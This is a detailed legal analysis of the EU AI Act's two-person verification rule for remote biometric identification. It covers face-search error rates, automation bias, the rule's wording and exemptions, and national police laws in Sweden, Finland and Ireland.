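# Two-person verification of remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act, compared with military two-person rules

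## What are remote biometric identification, automation bias and two-person rules?

Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their face, voice or other biometric data with a reference database. Police use it when they compare a still from a security camera with a collection of custody photographs, and a shop uses it when its cameras check every customer against a list of people it has banned. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

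Armed forces have required a second person for much longer than the EU has. Under a military two-person rule, no one may be alone with a critical weapon or component, or operate it alone. The best-known cases concern nuclear weapons. Both the military and EU rules involve a second person before a decision takes effect, but that person may serve a quite different purpose in each.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems on the market only under strict obligations on matters such as data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. For chatbots and similar systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing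 with a machine. The great majority of systems, such as spam filters, are in the lowest level, and the Act adds no rules for them.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that begins with remote biometric identification. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so two-person verification does not bind anyone yet.

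*Article 3* of the Act splits responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In a face search, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer might be a police force, an airport or a supermarket. The provider has to build in the means of human oversight or specify what the deployer should do, and the deployer's staff then look at the matches.

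### What counts, and what does not

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions for a system to count as remote biometric identification. Its purpose must be to identify people by their biometric data, it must do so without their active involvement, and it must compare their data with data in a reference database. *Recital 15*, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, lists voice, gait, posture, heart rate and odour as biometric data alongside the face. Clothes are not on the list, so software that tracks a person through a station by their red scarf falls outside the definition.

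The Act also leaves out one-to-one authentication, which checks that a person is who they claim to be. For example, a phone that unlocks for its owner's face compares the face in front of it only with the one the owner stored. The Act calls this "biometric verification", which is easy to confuse with the verification by people that Article 14(5) requires. Identification compares one face with many, without a claim about who the person is. *Recital 17* justifies leaving authentication out because it probably has a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote identification may process the data of many people who have taken no active part in it.

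The Act also distinguishes live use from later use. A "real-time" system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, as when a camera scans a crowd. A "post" system works on existing material, such as last week's footage. The Act bans live identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes: the targeted search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, the prevention of imminent threats to life or of terrorist attacks, and the search for suspects in certain serious crimes. The European Commission interprets the Act as classifying uses under these exceptions as high-risk, along with remote identification that is not live or not for law enforcement. Article 14(5) therefore applies both to an officer who receives an alert in the street and to a detective who searches an archive.

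### A face search, step by step

Suppose a detective has a picture of a thief from a shop camera, called the probe image, and wants to know the thief's name. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a large evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the stages that follow, which are much the same across products.

The software first finds the face in the picture. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. There is no standard template. Among the products that NIST tested, templates ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, and each developer kept the contents secret. The software then compares the probe's template with the ones it has already made for every photograph in the database. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which is higher when the two faces are more alike.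 The score is on the developer's own scale and is not the probability that the pictures show the same person.

NIST illustrates this with a made-up search in which Pat scores 3.142, Bob 2.998, Ben 1.602 and Zeke 0.707. The software discards any result that scores below a set threshold, so the threshold determines which candidates a human sees. A threshold of 3.0 would return only Pat, and a threshold of 3.2 would return nobody.

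A live watchlist needs a high threshold because most passers-by are not on the list, so most searches should return nothing. A person steps in only when there is an alert. Investigators, by contrast, usually set the threshold at zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates, which the software returns as a candidate list ranked by score. The list is full even if the person sought is not in the database, because the software returns the highest scores however low they are. NIST therefore puts the false positive rate of such a search at 100%, and a person has to review every list.

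The reviewer compares the probe with the candidate's photograph, or with the candidate if they are present, and usually reaches one of three conclusions: the same person, different people, or pictures too poor to tell. Developers do not design face recognition software to conclude that two pictures show different people, because a low score may come from two different faces or from a bad picture of the right one. NIST found that even with the algorithms of 2018, which were far better than earlier ones, at least 5% of images gave scores too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, although the right person was often at the top of the list. Algorithms have improved since then, but some pictures are still blurred or badly lit.

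People act on an identification only after the review. For example, an officer stops a man in the street, a detective opens a line of enquiry, or a guard asks a customer to leave. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify the identification just before this step.

### False matches and missed matches

A false match occurs when the system reports that two samples come from the same person and they do not. A missed match occurs when the system fails to return a person who is in the database. Engineers measure false matches with the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people outside the database that return somebody. They measure missed matches with the false negative identification rate, which is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

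The size of the database also matters, because identification compares a person with everyone in it, whereas authentication makes only one comparison. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, an impostor who tries to unlock a single phone has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. When the same system searches a database of 100,000 people for someone who is not in it, it makes 100,000 comparisons. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, if the comparisons are independent.

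Scanning large crowds has a similar effect. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people in a day, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the system spots nine of the ten and raises a false alert for one in every thousand of the others, it produces nine correct alerts and about fifty false ones. Roughly 85% of the people it flags are then the wrong people, even though it is right about 99.9% of everyone it scans. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies wherever wanted people are rare. This high share of false alerts is the practical reason for having someone check an alert before acting on it.

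### Automation bias

Human review helps only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. People with this bias watch the system less closely and, in severe cases, follow it against the evidence. The bias leads to two kinds of error.

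An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not report it. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had been watching a film, died in the collision.

A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong automated recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. The British Post Office scandal is an example, though it involved ordinary accounting software and not AI. The software produced faulty accounts, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. According to Kahn and colleagues, those who relied on the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. A face search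 is closely comparable, because there too a computer's output points to a named person and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

Automation bias is one of the few psychological terms in the AI Act. Under Article 14, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of this bias.

Reviewing a match exposes a person mainly to commission errors. The reviewer starts with a proposed match, such as "this is Pat", and may accept it despite contrary evidence, such as the shape of an ear or a record that Pat was in prison that day. Reviewers can rarely catch missed matches, because when the software fails to recognise a wanted man walking past a camera, there is no alert to review. Candidate lists leave some room for omission errors, since a detective may conclude from a list without the thief that the thief is not in the database. A second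 reviewer is still mainly useful for stopping false matches, but each additional reviewer could also wrongly reject a true match.

Reviewers can wrongly confirm a match even without automation bias, because comparing the faces of strangers is difficult. A reviewer who had not seen the system's result might still mistake two similar-looking people for the same person. A second reviewer therefore has to compensate for both deference to the machine and the ordinary limits of human eyesight and memory for faces, and a measure that helps with one may not help with the other.

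### Consent and checking

Under dual authorization, an act cannot go ahead unless two people or two authorities both consent, so either can stop it by refusing. For example, a bank vault may open only with two keys, held by two employees. The second keyholder doesn't need to count the money or judge whether the vault should be opened that day, and protects the money because the first cannot get in alone. Dual authorization guards against thieves, rogue officers and people acting under threat.

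In other cases, the second person is there to catch honest mistakes rather than to prevent deliberate harm. For example, a nurse may recalculate a dose that a colleague has worked out. This check is useful only if the second nurse would notice an error.

Consent and checking make different demands on the two people. Consent fails when they conspire, or when one of them gets hold of both keys. A second keyholder with the same training, information and even mistaken beliefs as the first still protects the vault just as well from a lone thief. Shared beliefs do weaken checking, because it depends on independence, the degree to which one checker's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Two reviewers who study the same blurred picture, both knowing that the computer ranked this candidate first, may well agree for the same bad reason, in which case the second review adds little protection.

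A single rule can involve both checking and consent. Article 14(5) blocks any action on a match until two people have confirmed it, so either of them can stop it, much as a keyholder can. But their task is to verify the identification, which is checking. Military two-person rules, especially those for nuclear weapons, exist mostly to ensure that no one can act alone, which is a matter of consent. Any comparison has to account for this difference, because a rule that is excellent at keeping a lone officer away from a weapon may give no reason to expect that a second reviewer will notice a wrong match.

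## What exactly does Article 14(5) require?

The first of Article 14(5)'s two sentences sets out two-person verification, and the second allows the exemptions. Almost every phrase in the first sentence affects how much it protects someone whom the software has wrongly matched.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The words "no action or decision" set no minimum level of seriousness, whereas EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions only when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 14(5), two people must verify a match before a shop bans a customer for life and, on the plain wording, even before a guard follows a customer down an aisle. Automatic responses probably count too. If an alert locks a door or sends a customer's photograph to every guard on duty, the shop has acted on the match, even though no employee chose to do so at that moment. Showing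 the match to the people who will verify it is the only step that has to come before verification.

The action must also be "on the basis of the identification resulting from the system". A guard who sees a man slip a bottle under his coat can stop him at once, whatever the cameras have reported. It is harder to say what the action is based on when an alert sends a guard over to a man, and the guard then thinks he remembers him from last week's theft. The shop could argue that it acted on the guard's memory, but the guard would not have looked at the man without the alert, and he walked over expecting to see a thief. The courts have not settled how much other evidence a deployer needs before its action no longer rests on the match, because Article 14(5) does not apply yet.

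Article 14(5) requires a match to be "separately verified and confirmed". Verifying a match means checking it, and confirming it means agreeing that it is right. A supervisor who countersigns a colleague's report without looking at the pictures has confirmed the match without verifying it, so a countersignature alone should not be enough. "Separately" suggests two checks rather than one joint check, and two guards who look at the same screen and talk until they agree have arguably made only one. However, the drafters did not write "independently", and a person can carry out a separate check while knowing what a colleague concluded.

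"Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies and other bodies that the law treats as persons. A second algorithm therefore cannot replace a second reviewer. A deployer may well benefit from running the same picture through a rival product, but it still needs two people to verify the result.

These people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority matters because a reviewer who cannot reject a match provides no check on the system. Article 14(4) separately requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output. A trainee guard whose manager has already confirmed a match may have formal authority to reject it but be unable to do so in practice. The Act sets no standard of competence, such as a number of training hours or a face-comparison test, so providers and deployers have to judge for themselves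 what is "necessary".

### Who has to do what

Article 14(5) concerns what a deployer does, but the Act frames it as a design requirement on the provider. It refers back to Article 14(3), which lets a provider build an oversight measure into the product, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

A built-in measure in a face search product could keep the button that alerts the guards inactive until two people, logged in to different accounts, had each confirmed the match. Alternatively, the provider could use the instructions to tell the deployer to have two trained employees check every match. The built-in measure is harder to skip, but it only ensures that two accounts are used, so an employee who knows a colleague's password could enter both confirmations.

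Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions call for two reviewers and a shop lets one guard act alone, the shop breaches Article 26. If the provider leaves the requirement out of its instructions, the provider is at fault, but the deployer's responsibility is less clear. The deployer could argue that it followed the instructions it had. But Recital 73, which deals with human oversight, describes the requirement as a limit on what the deployer may do, and a court could rely on it to hold the deployer responsible as well.

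Article 12(3) adds a duty to keep records, which applies only to remote biometric identification. The system must be able to log at least four things:

- when each use of the system began and ended
- which reference database it searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Deployers must keep logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An inspector can learn from such a log which two people verified a match. The Act doesn't require the log to show how long each person looked, what each could see at the time, or whether one of them initially rejected the match, though a provider can choose to record all of this.

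Under Article 99, a provider whose product lacks the required oversight measures, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two limits, and each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. The authorities setting a fine must consider how serious the breach was and what harm it did.

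### How light compliance may be

Recital 73 makes the requirement considerably easier to meet than the article alone suggests. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

According to the recital, one of the two people may be the system's operator, so a deployer needs only one extra person for each match. This saves money, but the operator is already involved in the case when she checks the match. She may have picked the still from the footage, cropped it and read the incident report before she saw any candidates.

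The two people may also come from different organisations. A small shop with a single guard on the night shift could send its matches to a monitoring company for the second check. An outside reviewer who has never met the guard may find it easier to disagree with him, but a company that sells these checks in bulk has a commercial reason to make each one quick.

The recital also says that the requirement should not create "unnecessary burden or delays" and that it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. This could mean that a log entry is sufficient proof that two people checked the match, so they need not write reports, or that the log entries are all the law requires. The first, narrower reading fits the article better, because the article requires two people to verify the identification and a click is not in itself a verification. In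 practice, the difference may be hard to enforce. If a guard clicks "confirm" and a colleague in another city does the same three seconds later, the log looks the same as it would after two careful comparisons, unless the provider has chosen to record the timing.

### What the text leaves open

Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer. A deployer could hide it, or could tell the second reviewer that a colleague has already confirmed the match and is waiting. Two people verify the match in either case, but telling the second reviewer this gives them a reason to agree that is unrelated to the faces.

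Article 14(5) also does not specify how much of the system's output a reviewer should see. A reviewer may see the similarity score, the candidate's rank and the reason the person is on a watchlist, or only two photographs. Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, which could be an argument for showing them the score, though not necessarily before they have compared the faces.

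Article 14(5) also doesn't say what happens when reviewers disagree. If one of two reviewers rejects the match, the deployer cannot act, because only one person has confirmed it. But the article requires confirmation by "at least two" people and doesn't forbid the deployer from asking a third. If, for example, each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers who must both agree will wrongly confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If a third reviewer decides whenever the first two disagree, the figure rises to 10.4%, because any two mistakes out of three are enough to confirm a false match.

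A third reviewer can also help confirm more true matches. If each reviewer correctly confirms 90% of true matches, two reviewers will both confirm only 81%, whereas at least two out of three will confirm about 97%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much a rule for disagreements can change the results. A deployer that kept asking reviewers until two said yes would remove most of the protection while arguably complying with the wording.

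The text also sets no minimum time for a check and does not list what a reviewer must look at. Two people could compare the same pair of blurred photographs, or one could compare the faces while the other checked whether the suspect was abroad that day. The second arrangement would often catch more errors because it uses different evidence for each check. It is unclear whether it would comply, since each person must verify the identification and a court might not accept a check of travel records alone as verification.

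### Which systems the requirement covers

The requirement applies only to remote biometric identification, which is listed in point 1(a) of Annex III. The same list includes two other high-risk biometric uses, sorting people by sensitive traits such as ethnic origin and inferring their emotions, but neither requires a second reviewer.

In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), most borderline cases depend on whether people are actively involved in their own identification. Informing them about the cameras does not make them so. They have to take part, for instance by deliberately presenting themselves to a sensor that is set up for this purpose. The Commission applies this test to many examples, including these:

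| Use | Remote biometric identification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster searches its archive for public figures | Yes | The people in the footage take no part in the search |
| A stadium searches its recordings for an offender after an incident | Yes | Visitors take no part in the search |
| Surveillance cameras on the ceiling of a metro station identify passengers | Yes | Passengers do nothing to be identified |
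| A metro station uses face scans as tickets | No | Passengers approach the sensor to get in |
| A stadium uses face recognition at its entrance to keep out banned people | No | Visitors step in front of the system to get in |
| A border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport | No | This is one-to-one authentication |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database for the face | Yes | The search goes beyond authentication |

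Article 14(5) does not always match the need for a second reviewer to the harm a mistake would do. Labelling an archive clip with a politician's name is an action based on an identification, so on the plain wording a broadcaster needs two people to confirm the name, even if the worst outcome is a wrong caption in a catalogue. A football supporter whom the entrance system mistakes for a banned hooligan may miss the match and be publicly humiliated, yet Article 14(5) gives him no second reviewer. The Commission reasons that he chose to step in front of the camera, but he had little choice if he wanted to see the match.

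The test could give shops an odd incentive. Cameras above the aisles that compare every customer with a list of banned people are probably covered, because they resemble the cameras on the metro ceiling. A camera at the door that customers must face before a barrier opens is more like the stadium entrance, so it may not be covered. A shop might therefore avoid the requirement by moving its camera and marking a spot on the floor, while keeping the same software and list.

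A provider cannot take its product out of the high-risk class just by promising that people will review the results. The Commission holds that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. A provider relying on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

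### An example: a flare at a football match

Suppose a spectator throws a flare that burns a steward. The club's ceiling cameras recorded it, and the club has software that can compare a face with the photographs of its season-ticket holders. Suppose also that the club has permission under data protection law, which it needs because, as the Commission points out, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful.

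An operator in the control room picks the clearest still and runs the search. The software returns ten candidates, with a man named Mark at the top. The operator compares his photo with the still and concludes that they show the same person. Under Recital 73, she can be the first verifier. The second might be the club's head of security or an employee of its security contractor.

The club may not cancel Mark's ticket or ban him from the ground until the second person has also confirmed the match. Until then, it also may not name him to the police as the thrower, because that would be an action based on the identification. It could give them the recording at any time, since the footage does not depend on the match.

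If the head of security confirms the match, the log records both verifiers' identities and the club can act. If he notices that the ears differ and rejects the match, the club may not act on it, but it can still investigate by other means, such as asking the stewards what they saw or checking who had tickets for that block. If this evidence points to someone, the club can act on it without two-person verification. It is less clear whether the club can do so if it checks only Mark's ticket, and only because the software named him.

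This might be different if the police had asked the club to run the search. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police, so the exemption could apply if EU or national law provides for it.

At the next home match, the club might use the same software at its turnstiles to keep out people it has banned. A single guard could then turn away a visitor who only looks like a banned person. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a web page of examples, excludes an even more automated "smart corridor" that recognises registered visitors as they walk through, while guards or automatic doors stop everyone else.

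### Awareness of automation bias

Both reviewers may defer to the software, so the value of Article 14(5) depends partly on how the Act deals with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the Act's approach weak. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to inform, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that providers should also have to take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

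Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act assigns the duty to the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and working environment and does much of the training. All of these affect how far people rely on a machine. In a face search, for example, the provider decides whether a score appears in large red digits next to the photograph, and the deployer decides whether a reviewer sees twenty matches in a shift or six hundred. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to make their staff aware of it, to the extent that they control its causes, because the staff they assign must be competent and trained. This is a plausible reading of the Act but not an established one.

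Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves that a person was biased; proof usually requires many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the reviewers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. For face matches, the time stamps may not show how long either person spent on a particular match, because Article 12(3) requires the log to cover at least the start and end of each use of the system, not of each review.

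Another obstacle they describe is that proving a decision was biased requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This is less of a problem for face matches than for most uses of AI. In hiring, people may disagree about what a fair selection looks like, but the man with the flare either is Mark or is not, and later evidence will often settle the matter. It is still hard to establish why two people both confirmed a false match, since they may have deferred to the software or honestly mistaken one face for another.

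Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias could lead people to reject too many correct results. Two-person verification would make this worse, because either reviewer can block a true match. Their main practical proposal is for technical standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the duty can develop with the evidence.

### The legal position at the end of 2026

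Article 14(5) was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027. An implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms the new date. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 14(5). In its online edition of the Act, the European Commission marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and none are in Article 14.

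The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. A product that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A harmonised standard could answer many of the questions that Article 14(5) leaves open, such as whether reviewers should work without seeing each other's answers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the European Parliament listed the others as still in development.

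The draft standard most relevant to two-person verification is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was under development in December 2025, when Spain's AI supervisory agency named it in a guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It had not become a harmonised standard by October 2026.

AESIA's guide adds very little on Article 14(5). It restates the requirement and tells organisations to include "a procedure" for separate verification in their governance model, but doesn't describe one. Its two running examples are a system that grants social aid and an insulin pump, neither of which identifies people. The guide proposes deliberate test errors as a general way to detect overreliance, not specifically for biometrics.

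AESIA's guide could mislead readers about what counts as biometric identification. It calls a search of an entire population "identification" and a search of a limited group "recognition", and says the Act refers to identification. A reader might conclude that a shop's list of forty banned customers is too small to count, but the Commission's draft guidelines accept a reference database with only one person's data. AESIA's guide is not binding, and the agency planned to revise it after the Omnibus.

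The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, and they were apparently still a draft in late November. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that the consultation closed on 23 July, with business groups objecting that the draft left legal uncertainties and could make too many systems high-risk. Uuk's (2026) roundup of 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, listed several recent steps by the Commission but no final version. The examples of the archive and the stadium could therefore still change. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

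These guidelines address which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on human oversight in 2026. Until those guidelines or the standard appear, a provider designing a verification screen for December 2027 has to decide for itself what the second reviewer should see.

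## Who is exempt, and what protection remains?

The second sentence of Article 14(5) exempts an organisation from two-person verification only if it uses the system for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, and EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate for that use. A police force is therefore exempt only where such a law applies. A supermarket looking for shoplifters on its own account cannot be exempt, because it is not acting for a law enforcement authority.

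### What an exempting law has to say

The Act gives lawmakers very little guidance on the exemption. *Recital 73* justifies it by the "specificities" of the four fields but does not identify those specificities. Article 14(5) does not require a law to give reasons, present evidence or limit the exemption to urgent cases, so a single clause in a police statute might be enough to create an exemption. The Act is stricter about live police searches. The Swedish government's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), a draft law with commentary, explains that a member state wanting to allow them must specify the qualifying purposes and offences and set detailed rules for authorising each use.

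Article 14(5) applies the word "disproportionate" to a protection that burdens the authorities. Courts normally ask whether a measure against a person, such as a house search, is disproportionate to its purpose. Under Article 14(5), lawmakers presumably have to weigh the time and staff that a second check takes against the harm it prevents. Careful lawmakers might drop the check for live alerts about an imminent attack and keep it for searches of old footage, but careless drafting might exempt everything the police do.

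The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights limits exemptions, because it binds member states when they apply EU law. As the Swedish government's commentary summarises it, the Charter requires any restriction of a right to have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and serve a recognised public interest. An exemption that exposed people to wrongful arrest just to save a few minutes' work could fail that test.

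The Act creates no special procedure for challenging an exemption, but the ordinary ones apply. Someone arrested after a single check could ask a national court to disregard the exempting law, and that court could refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Commission could also take the member state to court. If the exemption were in an EU regulation, a national court could not set it aside itself and would have to refer the case.

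A person can bring such a challenge only if they know the police used face recognition, and countries differ on whether the police must tell them. A Finnish government draft, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026), would generally require the police to notify the target of an authorised search after finding them. The target would then have 30 days to go to court. The Swedish government's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025), a proposal on searches of existing material, concludes that no duty to notify is needed.

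The two-person verification requirement should still apply when a law does not mention it. Article 14(5) makes verification by two people the default, and an EU regulation applies without national lawmakers repeating it. The Swedish government starts from this principle in its commentary on live searches. According to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use of biometric recognition*, Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, made a similar point about the Act as a whole. A statute that never mentions a second reviewer hardly shows that lawmakers considered whether requiring a second would be disproportionate, though a police force could argue that a statute requiring one reviewer implicitly rejects two.

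### What national laws have done so far

Clear examples of the exemption in use are hard to find. Recent police laws and drafts mostly regulate who may authorise a search, and contain little about how many people must check the result.

Sweden's law on live identification, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. It allows the police and the Security Police to look for a particular person, such as a kidnapping victim or someone suspected of a serious crime. A court authorises searches to investigate or prosecute a crime, and a prosecutor authorises searches to prevent crime or enforce a sentence. The permit must name the person and state the purpose, area and period, which cannot exceed a month. In an emergency the police can start without a permit, but they must apply for one within 24 hours and delete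 the data if the application fails.

The Swedish law does not mention two-person verification or the exemption. From 2 December 2027, Swedish police should therefore need two people to confirm a live match, unless another law exempts them. In the 17 months before then, they can use the technology without this requirement. Under Sweden's proposal on later searches, a prosecutor would authorise them and weigh the reasons for them against the intrusion. The draft provisions do not mention a second reviewer either.

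Finland's draft, published for consultation in July 2026, also concerns later searches. An independent unit within the National Police Board would grant permits. Under the draft, the candidates from a face search are only indicative, and an official always makes the final decision about the result and what to do next. This describes one decision-maker, but the government does not call a second one disproportionate.

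The Finnish draft suggests another way around the requirement. It states that a system for later identification is not high-risk if it is used only for preparatory tasks. Article 14(5) covers only high-risk systems, so such a system would need no exemption. This argument is weak for an ordinary face search, because Article 6(3) requires that a system not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the name at the top of a candidate list strongly influences whom the police investigate.

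Ireland's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026*, which parliament passed in July, lets the national police carry out "biometric analysis" of material from an investigation, but not in real time. It expressly excludes "biometric identification", which it defines as comparing someone's data with a database of named people. The police may not use the results of an analysis until one member of their personnel has reviewed them and found them reliable enough.

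The permitted analysis includes searching footage to locate a known person. Finland's draft treats a similar task, searching airport video for a person with a photograph from social media, as a form of biometric identification. If the Finnish view is right, the Irish label makes no difference, because a member state cannot narrow an EU definition by using another word. The Irish police would then need two reviewers, even though national law requires only one.

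The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, a critical commentary, argues that the Irish law attempts to evade the AI Act, and that foreign police could send footage to Ireland to avoid their own authorisation rules. It quotes the minister telling parliament that the law draws its distinction "irrespective of what the AI Act says". Ireland may still address the exemption directly. Biometric Update's *Irish government backs bill on police use of biometric recognition* reports that the government has approved drafting a separate law on live and later identification.

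Germany and Italy have also been legislating, but it is unclear from press reports whether either country has lifted two-person verification. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* describes opposition warnings about legality and excessive surveillance. In Italy, Il Sole 24 Ore reported on a draft decree requiring police to seek a prosecutor's authorisation within 24 hours of starting an after-the-fact search. The government approved the decree in August 2026, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* described it as still awaiting publication.

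Many countries have little reason to legislate quickly. According to the survey of other member states in Finland's draft, several, including Austria, Greece, Hungary and Spain, have postponed dealing with the authorisation of later searches. An exemption could also be in an older police or border law whose title does not mention AI, so the few recent laws do not prove that no country has one.

### Checks on the search and checks on the match

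If a law lifts two-person verification, other rules still require human involvement. Some concern whether the police may search for a person at all, and others concern whether the system found the right person, which is the question Article 14(5) addresses.

| Rule | How many people must check | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, authorisation of live police searches | One court or independent authority; no number of people set | Whether the search is necessary and proportionate |
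| Article 26(10), authorisation of targeted later searches | One court or administrative authority; no number of people set | Whether the search is lawful and strictly necessary |
| Articles 5 and 26(10), decisions after a match | No number set | Whether there are grounds for a decision beyond the system's output |
| Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive | No number set; in practice at least one | The decision about the person |
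| Eurodac, match on a face alone | One trained expert | Whether the faces match |
| Prüm II, match in another country's database | One qualified member of staff | Whether the match is right, before personal details follow |

An authorisation under Article 5 does little to catch a false match. Suppose a judge examines the evidence against a suspected bomber named Karl and the reasons for searching a railway station, then allows the police to look for him there. If the system mistakes a commuter for Karl the next day, the judge's review does not protect the commuter, because it took place before the alert.

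The same limit applies to later searches under Article 26(10), many of which do not need a permit. The police must seek one beforehand, or within 48 hours of starting, when they carry out a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. They need none for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. In the Finnish government's interpretation, this includes comparing a security camera picture with police databases to identify the person in it. On that reading, the kind of search most likely to bring an unrelated person under suspicion would need no permit. Finnish police expect to need only about ten permits a year.

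Articles 5 and 26(10) also forbid decisions with an adverse legal effect that rest solely on the system's output. This protection is closer to Article 14(5), but one gap is that it leaves out police actions with no clear legal effect, such as following a person or asking their neighbours about them, whereas Article 14(5) covers any action.

The other gap is the meaning of "solely". On a lenient reading, an officer who looks at the two photographs and agrees with the system has added a human judgement, so the decision no longer rests solely on the output. That officer's glance would then be the only check. On a stricter reading, the officer needs separate evidence, such as a phone record that puts the suspect near the scene. This could protect people better than a second reviewer, since a phone record does not depend on how similar two faces look.

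The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice, leaves a similar gap. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise such decisions only if it provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention. The directive does not specify a number of reviewers or require anyone to compare two faces.

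### Experts at the EU's databases

Two EU systems do require someone to check the match itself. Eurodac holds the fingerprints and facial images of asylum seekers and some other migrants. Under its 2024 regulation, a trained expert must check a match based only on a facial image, while a fingerprint expert checks fingerprint matches where necessary. Prüm II lets police forces search one another's databases. After a biometric search, a qualified staff member in the country that ran the search must confirm the match manually before the other country sends the person's name and other core details.

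In both cases the rule requires expertise or qualification instead of a second person. A requirement for one expert can be a minimum to which Article 14(5) adds another person, so a government would stretch the wording if it cited these rules as proof that EU law considers two people disproportionate. Many Eurodac checks are probably outside Article 14(5) anyway, because the system may not count as remote. An asylum seeker who places their fingers on a scanner takes an active part in the identification, even if they have little choice.

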